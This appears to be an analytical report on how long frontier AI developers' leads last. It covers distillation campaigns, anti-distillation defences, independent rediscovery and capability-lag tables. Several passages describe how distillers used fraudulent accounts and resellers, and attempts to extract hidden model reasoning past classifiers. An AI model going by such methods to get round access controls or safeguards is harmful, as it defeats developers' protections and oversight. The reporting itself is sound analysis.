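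Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues needed far fewer examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it think longer. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so they probably brought out ability it already had from pretraining. If so, a follower with a weak base model would gain much less.

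Distillation seems to be less useful as a replacement for pretraining. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling from an existing teacher beat ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary pretraining did at least as well. A teacher too strong for its student could even make the result worse. These students were trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, which a rival rarely gets.

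Developers have since run tests with much stronger teachers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student that saw the complete reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made copying less effective, but the student trained on summaries was still a strong model. Without the student's score before training, it is unclear how much of either result came from distillation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that students did better with exact reasoning than with summaries in coding and defensive security.

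Anthropic also found that distilled students improved in subjects the copied exchanges hardly mentioned, including biology and cybersecurity. Gudibande and colleagues had found the opposite with ChatGPT. Both results could be right, since general reasoning applies to more tasks than a writing style does, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". A developer that lacks its own training pipeline for some skill can gain a lot from a little distilled data, but much of the other use of distillation is routine cleaning and refining of data the developer already has.

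A student model could in principle surpass its teacher if the teacher only writes tasks or grades attempts, because the student then learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

### The accusations of 2026

In that February 2026 account, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic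 to it within 24 hours.

The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges for May to July. Some of that increase may come from accounts it identified later. The table gives Anthropic's September counts and the daily averages calculated from them.

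| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts include exchanges that weren't used as training examples. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's, saving some of them for training. Counting accounts can also miss data obtained in other ways. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors.

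The US government added its own accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. When DeepSeek published the figure, it said that earlier research and experiments were excluded.

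Parts of the advisory are hard to follow. It lists four Claude models among the models DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but all four came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later updates. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents are useful because they don't come from the accusers. Reuters concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built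 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The published cases show that the practice is common, but they mostly involve small student models and older teacher models, so they don't show that China's best models depend on it.

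### How much of the narrowing gap does it explain?

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", in the translation in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

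Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in an interview for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian also said the technique is common throughout the industry. Distillation in general is common, but that doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts.

The US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published counts cannot resolve this disagreement because they measure how much data the companies collected, not how much that data improved their models.

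Chinese developers have done original work on architecture. DeepSeek, for example, couldn't have got latent attention by training on ChatGPT's answers. Distillation probably explains more of the catching up in coding and the use of software tools, which the campaigns targeted, than in model efficiency. Overall, distillation therefore seems more likely to be one factor among several than the main reason, though it may well be the main reason for some skills.

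Anthropic's new defences could provide a better test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models fall further behind on the targeted skills over the next year, the American explanation will look stronger. The test will be imperfect, because distillers can switch to other companies' models and the US is tightening chip restrictions at the same time.

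### Defences short of withdrawing the model

Anthropic and OpenAI now concentrate on protecting their models' reasoning. Claude shows customers only a summary of its reasoning, classifiers block attempts to extract the original, and new accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation to obtain it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

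Even a 99% reduction may not be enough. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. The comparison is rough, because many of those exchanges would be unsuitable for training and the ones that get past the defences may be the least useful. But Anthropic found large benefits from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

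The defences also make things harder for honest customers. O'Shei argues that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, before it does any damage. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens, as 许 reports. The sum is probably small for a company of its size. At an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens, ten trillion tokens would bring in $50 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about eleven hours.

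### Selling access or keeping the model internal

A developer can completely prevent rivals from training on its best model's outputs by not selling access to that model. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Distillation attempts did target Fable, its most capable generally available model at the time. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

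Anthropic had reasons other than competition for limiting access. It argues, for example, that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Outsiders can't tell how much distillation influenced its decisions about Mythos. The company also keeps some models entirely internal. According to 机器之心, the loss curve that Anthropic published in December 2026 revealed three generations of powerful internal models.

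The longer a leader keeps a model internal, the longer rivals must wait to copy its skills. Suppose the leader tests a new model for two months before releasing it, and a rival needs three months to collect answers and train on them. Unless it develops those skills itself, the rival gets them at least five months after the leader did. If the leader delays release by another six months, the minimum rises to eleven months. Restricting one model doesn't stop rivals from distilling others that are nearly as good. According to Chen and Zhang, Anthropic's June letter described distillation as a way for China to reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner, although the campaigns Anthropic had found were against weaker models.

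The main cost of withholding a model is the lost revenue that could have funded the next one. Suppose distillation helps the rival as much as tripling its effective compute (a guess), and that the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Preventing distillation then adds 4.9 months to the leader's lead. But if the lost sales slow the growth of the leader's compute from the usual fourfold a year, the lead shrinks a little every month.

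| Yearly growth in the leader's compute after it stops selling its best model | Lead lost per year | Time until the leader would have done better to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.3 months | 46 months |
| Twofold | 3.1 months | 19 months |
| None | 6.1 months | 10 months |

In this example, a company could keep its best model to itself for years if sales of its older models could support it. A company that depends on its newest model would be worse off within a year or two if it did the same. The calculation leaves out what the leader could gain by using the model in its own research. It also leaves out customers who switch to a rival's product, which would give the rival more money for chips.

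A leader that used its model only internally would also lose feedback from customers, whose requests show where a model fails and make good training material. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its own model to collect developers' sessions and run them through Claude. Without customers, the leader would learn mostly from its own staff, who aren't typical users.

The choice also depends on what the secret architecture does. If it mainly makes the model cheaper to train and run, like company A's, the leader can sell access and still have lower costs than anyone who trains a copy on the model's answers. If it mainly gives the model skills no other model has, a distiller would try to copy those skills, so the leader has more reason to wait or to sell only to customers it trusts.

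## Independent discovery of the same idea

Rivals can't distil the leader's best model if the leader keeps it to itself, but they can still discover the same idea independently. The earlier example of how long a secret lasts assumed a rate of 0.4 a year for independent discovery, the highest of any channel. That figure was a guess, which the history of invention and a few recent cases in AI help to assess.

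### The theory of multiple discovery

Many discoveries have been made independently by more than one person. The classic study, according to *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), is a 1922 survey by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who listed 148 cases. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Adams and Le Verrier both predicted the planet Neptune. Ogburn thought that existing knowledge mattered at least as much as talent. Every generation has some very able people, but nobody could build a steamboat before there were steam engines, and once there were, somebody was very likely to try.

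In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a summary of his work. On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. The summary gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again. Merton also thought that many discoveries look unique only because other people stopped looking when they read the published result. If a company keeps its method secret, its rivals have no published result to make them stop, so they keep looking.

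The theory that different people often make the same discovery independently seems to have been discovered independently itself. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers and Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the pattern over the previous century and a half.

Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, applied the argument to famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, and one history lists eight inventors of the steamboat. He argues that inventors respond to the same demand, and that when a part suddenly becomes cheap, the same product becomes possible for all of them. Most inventions are also small steps, so people who have reached the same point tend to take the next step at about the same time, and physics limits which designs can work.

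All of this applies to AI developers, who read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same bottlenecks, such as the memory that long texts take up. But Lemley also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who linked simultaneous invention to wide access to shared knowledge. When people guard what they know, fewer others can invent. If frontier developers keep publishing less, they will gradually make it harder for rivals to rediscover their ideas.

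A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Lemley also points to modern patent lawsuits, 90% to 98% of which target independent inventors rather than copiers. These lawsuits are a better sample, though a defendant may have developed the product years after the patent holder did. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, writing on the patent law site IPWatchdog (2011), complained that Lemley hadn't verified that his historical cases were inventions or that they were simultaneous. Lemley rejected their critique in *Lemley Responds* (2011) and objected to its personal attacks.

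For an AI developer, the time between independent discoveries matters more than the number of cases. The list of 148 includes the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume, which Boyle found in 1662 and Mariotte in 1676. In a later collection of 264 multiples, Merton found that only about a fifth were made within a year of each other, and about a third took ten years or more. The theory gives good reason to expect that somebody will rediscover a secret architecture, but much less reason to expect it within months. The gap may be shorter in modern AI research, where far more people work on the same problem than in 17th-century physics.

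### Five rivals looking for one idea

Suppose five rivals are looking for the leader's idea, each with a 0.25 rate of discovery per year. Their combined rate is 1.25, so the first rival finds it after 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 years on average. By the survival formula, the chance that nobody finds it within two years is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. The combined rate is about three times the 0.4 in the earlier example, which would correspond to five rivals with a rate of 0.08 each.

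The answer depends heavily on how similar the rivals are and how unusual the idea is.

| Assumption | Average time to first rediscovery | Median | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent rivals, 0.25 each | 0.8 years | 7 months | 8% |
| Five rivals so alike that they would all find it together | 4 years | 2.8 years | 61% |
| Even odds that the idea is easy (0.45 each) or hard (0.05 each) | 2.2 years | 9 months | 31% |
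| A very unusual idea, 0.02 each | 10 years | 7 years | 82% |

In the second row, the five rivals share the same training and priorities, so they count as one: if one overlooks the idea, they all do. This similarity protects the leader only if the leader thinks differently from them. Otherwise, the leader's recent discovery suggests that they are close to finding the idea too.

The third row is probably the most realistic, because nobody knows in advance how hard an idea is to find. If a year passes without a rediscovery, the leader can raise its estimate of the chance that the idea is a hard one from 50% to 88%. But a rival that found the idea would probably keep quiet about it, so a year of hearing nothing should raise the estimate by less than that.

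Lemley says that the rare inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or an experimental error. An architecture found through a bug might therefore stay secret longer than one that came from a planned research programme.

The 0.8 years in the first row is the time until the first rival finds the idea. The leader's advantage over any particular rival lasts four years on average, and all five rivals take about nine years on average to find the idea if they don't learn it from one another. A company that worries mainly about one strong competitor can therefore expect a longer lead than one that needs to stay ahead of everybody.

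### From o1 to R1

The best-documented recent case is reasoning training. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In its announcement, OpenAI named the general method, included several complete examples of the model's reasoning, and showed that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the way it rewarded answers. It also hid the full reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

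DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Google released one in December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a fairly full description of its training. The company started with its existing base model, V3. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a simple program gave each one a reward r, mainly according to whether the final answer was correct. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

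advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6. Training makes the correct answer's tokens more likely and the others' less likely. With only this procedure and a similar reward for using the right format, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME. DeepSeek also reported that rewarding each step and searching through a tree of possible solutions hadn't worked well.

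Moonshot published a detailed report on k1.5 but did not release the weights. It used a different algorithm from R1's, but it also rewarded final answers and did not use tree search or rewards for individual steps. k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%. So the two companies arrived at much the same simple method at the same time, though many outsiders had guessed that o1 used something more complicated.

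Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas that we did". US agencies later accused DeepSeek of distillation, but OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which would have made it hard to copy directly, and R1-Zero didn't learn from worked examples. In February 2024, seven months before o1's release, DeepSeek had also published its method of comparing answers within a group.

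But the followers had hints. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 on its successor, Strawberry. The o1 announcement was another hint. The Moonshot researcher Flood Sung later wrote that the company had known for more than a year that long written reasoning helped, but had given it a low priority because of the cost. After o1, the team studied public talks by OpenAI researchers and changed course.

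OpenAI's 2023 paper on rewarding individual steps was not a useful hint, since DeepSeek tried that approach, among others, and dropped it.

DeepSeek and Moonshot worked out the details themselves but knew roughly what to look for. They needed about four months after the release of o1. OpenAI's lead was about fourteen months if measured from the first reports of Q*, though nobody outside the company knows how much of the final method existed in 2023. The longer figure is the better guide to how long a lead could last if the developer can avoid announcing what it has found.

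### Would an architecture take longer?

Developers can try a new training method, such as reasoning training, on a model they already have, but a new architecture usually needs a model trained from the beginning, so each attempt costs more. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training, again excluding earlier experiments, at about $294,000, roughly a nineteenth of what it reported for V3. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reported a small version of the same effect on a number puzzle for about $30. OpenAI had also said publicly what kind of method it used, whereas customers of a model with a secret architecture might notice only that it was better or cheaper.

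Developers can also independently arrive at very similar smaller changes to an architecture. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published papers within days of each other on nearly the same way of reducing the computation attention requires. Both designs divide the earlier text into blocks. The model compares each new token with a short summary of every block, then applies full attention only to the blocks that match best. With 100,000 tokens in blocks of 500, for example, a token might need 200 comparisons with summaries and 4,000 with the tokens in the eight best blocks, about 24 times fewer than with full attention to all the text.

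The two designs differ in their details, and both built on public research, but there was hardly time for either company to copy the other. Both were trying to process long texts with less computation, and chips read memory more efficiently in blocks, which would have led them to the same idea.

The transformer's history suggests that independent discoveries match less closely when the advance is larger. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, Facebook researchers published a translation model that, like the transformer, could process a whole text in parallel during training. It combined attention with convolution, an operation that processes a few neighbouring words at a time. Facebook had identified the same problem as Google, but its solution did worse than the transformer in Google's translation test.

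If Google had kept the transformer secret, Facebook's researchers might have spent some time improving convolutions instead. But attention and most of the transformer's other parts were already public, so someone would very likely have tried removing the convolutions within a few years. Rivals would probably rediscover a modest architectural improvement about as quickly as a training method, but might need one to three years for something as different as the transformer. That range is based on very few cases.

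### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

On 5 December 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates.

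EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November, which would put the gap between a day and two months. If OpenAI had been an ordinary rival with a discovery rate of 0.25 a year, its chance of finding the weakness within two months would have been only 4%. So either OpenAI was far more likely to find it than that, or it had help.

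It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew there was something to find. "Reproduced" could mean that it did, whereas "separately found" suggests that it didn't. The government may also have been a go-between. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, in private talks going back to the summer. The government asked the companies to pause this work. There is no evidence that officials told one company about another's results, but a request to pause the work hints that it is promising.

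There were also public hints. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* had described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Any competitor could conclude that a strong model was worth trying on other ciphers.

The two findings may also overlap less than the headlines imply. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained how serious the weaknesses are, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

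Even so, the case is fairly strong evidence that two companies with similar models can reach similar results within weeks. It is weaker evidence about architectures, because researchers can check a mathematical attack on paper or with a modest computation, but may learn an architecture's value only after a large training run. People also hear about coincidences more often than about secrets that only one company holds.

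### Secrets that lasted

The table gives the time until outsiders found the same thing. It has sometimes taken much longer for anyone to learn who found it first.

| Secret | First found | Found by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970, GCHQ | 1976 | 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM | About 1990 | 16 years |
| Obstetric forceps | About 1600, the Chamberlen family | About 1720 | 120 years |
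| Renaissance's trading methods | From 1988 | Not known to have happened | Over 35 years |

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible but couldn't find a practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in about half an hour. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, but the secret had been worth little for two decades because other researchers had independently made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977.

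GCHQ could keep its discovery secret because its staff were bound by official secrecy and it had no product for outsiders to examine. A frontier AI developer has neither advantage. Cocks found his solution in half an hour, which also shows how much a clear statement of the problem can help the right person.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks ciphers by studying how small changes to a message affect the encrypted result. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American standard DES, and they strengthened the cipher against it. IBM kept the technique secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it.

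IBM had published the cipher, so outsiders could study the clues for over a decade. The secret probably lasted because few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s. Thousands of researchers now study neural networks, so a frontier developer can't expect the same protection. IBM also had little commercial reason to reveal or exploit the technique. Even this secret wasn't exclusive to IBM, since the NSA had apparently known about it already.

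Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA already knew of the weakness found in 2026. Wang's evidence is that the agency's 2015 list of approved algorithms left out a common size of elliptic curve, and that the agency still recommends algorithms from that list as a stopgap. This is only a conjecture, because the agency could simply have wanted a larger safety margin.

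The Chamberlens were a family of surgeons and physicians who delivered babies in England. According to traditional accounts, they brought their forceps in a large closed box, sent relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother. Only a few family members knew the design, which they inherited with the business, and nobody could work it out by examining a newborn. Few other surgeons attended births, so few people were trying to invent a rival tool. A company that used a secret model only internally would also keep outsiders from seeing it at work, but it couldn't limit the knowledge to one family or stop others from working on the problem.

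The American investment firm Renaissance Technologies runs the Medallion fund, which earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. The firm has only about 300 employees, pays them extremely well, lets them invest in the fund and binds them with strict agreements. It sued when two researchers left for a competitor. Outsiders can't buy the fund's predictions or distinguish its trades from everyone else's.

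A frontier AI developer can match Renaissance's pay, but it needs thousands of staff and many customers, and its researchers change jobs often. Renaissance also keeps its Medallion fund small on purpose, because larger trades would move prices and reduce profits, while an AI developer usually wants to grow. And Renaissance seems to depend on a large, changing collection of methods, so its record shows that a company can keep finding new secrets for decades, not that any one of them lasted that long.

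### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could speed up rediscovery, because a rival can have many agents try out ideas around the clock, but they would also help the leader find its next idea. Suppose the leader finds two valuable ideas a year, and each stays secret for an average of 0.8 years before rivals rediscover it. The leader then holds an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 secrets at a time. If AI doubles the rates of both discovery and rediscovery, the leader still holds 1.6 on average, but each lasts half as long. If AI doubles only the leader's rate, the average rises to 3.2, and if AI doubles only the rivals' rate, the average falls to 0.8.

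How soon rivals rediscover an idea depends partly on who has the best models. When everyone buys access to the same model, rivals that ask it similar questions will tend to get similar suggestions, which should make independent discovery more common. A leader with a better internal model can find ideas that the public one misses, but this protects its secret only until rivals have a comparable model. If they get one after six months and couldn't have found the idea before then, the average time to first rediscovery in the example with five rivals rises from 0.8 to 1.3 years, and the chance that no rival finds the idea within two years rises from 8% to 15%.

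The cryptography case is consistent with this. Both companies used models they hadn't released, and VandeHei reports less progress at Google. He also reports that the companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough compute, so a smaller rival with an equally good model might still have fallen behind. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently expect others to catch up before long, since they warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

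Compute would probably matter even more for rediscovering an architecture. AI agents can propose a thousand designs in a day, but someone still has to test which ones work at scale. If those tests remain expensive even as good ideas become easy to generate, AI will speed up rediscovery mainly for the few companies with enough chips to run them.

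## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

Outside AI, rivals have usually learned about a company's new technology in about a year. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American manufacturing companies and found that rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. If a secret architecture's median life were also a year, its total escape rate h would be about 0.7 per year.

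Rivals need time to copy a product even after they learn how it works. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products and found that copying one took about 70% as long as developing it and cost about 65% as much. If a company spent 18 months developing an architecture and its rivals learned the details a year later, they would need almost 13 more months to copy it at that rate, so the lead would last about two years.

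Companies value secrecy highly. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) used a 1994 survey in which managers at 1,478 American industrial research laboratories estimated the share of their innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing capabilities | 46% | 43% |
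| Patents | 35% | 23% |

An architecture is more like a process than a product, since customers buy the model's answers and never see the design. For processes, managers thought secrecy protected more innovations than being first did. But these are opinions, and they don't cover how many months the protection lasted.

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of projects that were three or more years ahead of their nearest competitor, excluding niche technologies that nobody else wanted to build. A forum thread can't show how common such leads are, but the discussion helped narrow down which ones are relevant. One reader pointed out that hardware develops more slowly than software and is easier to patent. Kokotajlo replied that when a patent stops others from trying, the resulting lead is a poor guide to advanced AI, where he expected several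 projects to race regardless.

Leads of several years have occurred in other technologies. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and the next company to do it, Blue Origin, succeeded in November 2025. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project. In both cases the followers knew the feat was possible, and their delay came mostly from building and testing physical equipment. An AI developer that learns a rival's architecture may already own all the chips it needs, so it may not face the same delay.

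### Turning points into months

To measure leads in AI, researchers need a scale that covers models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one by assuming, roughly, that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

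Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Among models without reasoning training, it rose by 6 points a year. A five-point gap equals 4.3 months at the current rate (5 ÷ 14 × 12), but would have equaled 10 months at the old rate of 6 points.

The other way to measure a lag is to find when the leaders first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, 5.2 points behind the best public model, which converts to a lag of 4.4 months. The first American model to score that high, GPT-5.4 Pro, also came 4.4 months before K3. The two methods don't always give such similar results, because the best score rises in jumps.

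The estimates are also a bit less precise than they look. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The bottom of that range would have put it seven months behind the Americans, and the top less than three.

### How long the best models have stayed ahead

GPT-4 probably had the longest lead of any recent model. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the first rival to match its score in Epoch AI's data, Claude 3 Opus, came eleven and a half months later. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with benchmark results mostly above GPT-4's, but didn't release it until February 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, passed GPT-4's score after 16 months. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was the first Chinese model in the data to pass it, after 18 months.

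Later leads have been much shorter. These figures are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Model | Released | First equal or better model from a rival | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 |
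| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

The seven-month figure for o3's lead treats Grok 4 as behind. But Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in less than three months, a gap far too small for the index to measure. If that counts as a tie, every lead in this table after GPT-4's lasted less than four months.

Chinese developers have been further behind, though not by a constant amount.

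| Best Chinese model at the time | Released | First American model with that score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had downloadable weights, so their figures also show the gap between closed and open models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, another leading open-weight model, in April 2026. GPT-5 had achieved a higher score eight and a half months earlier.

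By mid-August 2026, the best scores from three American companies, Google, xAI and Meta, were at levels that OpenAI had first reached five to six months earlier. All three were slightly below Kimi K3, though by less than the margin of error. A company can apparently have plenty of chips and well-known researchers and still be half a year behind.

These lags are probably somewhat shorter than the time the leaders' methods stayed private. Followers can tune their models for the benchmarks and distil the leaders' models, so they can match a leader's score without having found an equally good way to train.

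### A four-month lead that lasted eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 174, five points above the record that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set in September. At 14 points of progress a year, that is a lead of about four months. Epoch AI reported on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Fable 5.2.

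Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so OpenAI must have been well on the way to GPT-6.2 Astra before it could see what Fable 5.2 could do. Four months is how long the industry would normally take to gain five points, but how soon a rival catches up depends on the unreleased work it already has.

The tie also makes it hard to attribute the scores to a single secret method. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to mid-November, predicted a score of 168, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Both companies scored near the top of that range within days of each other. They may have found similar improvements or different ones of similar value.

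OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other's scores like this for two years. The table compares their best public models on days when one of them released something important.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | −1.2 |
| 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8.4 |
| 24 February 2025 | 142.7 | 141.8 | 0.9 |
| 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 | 5.6 |
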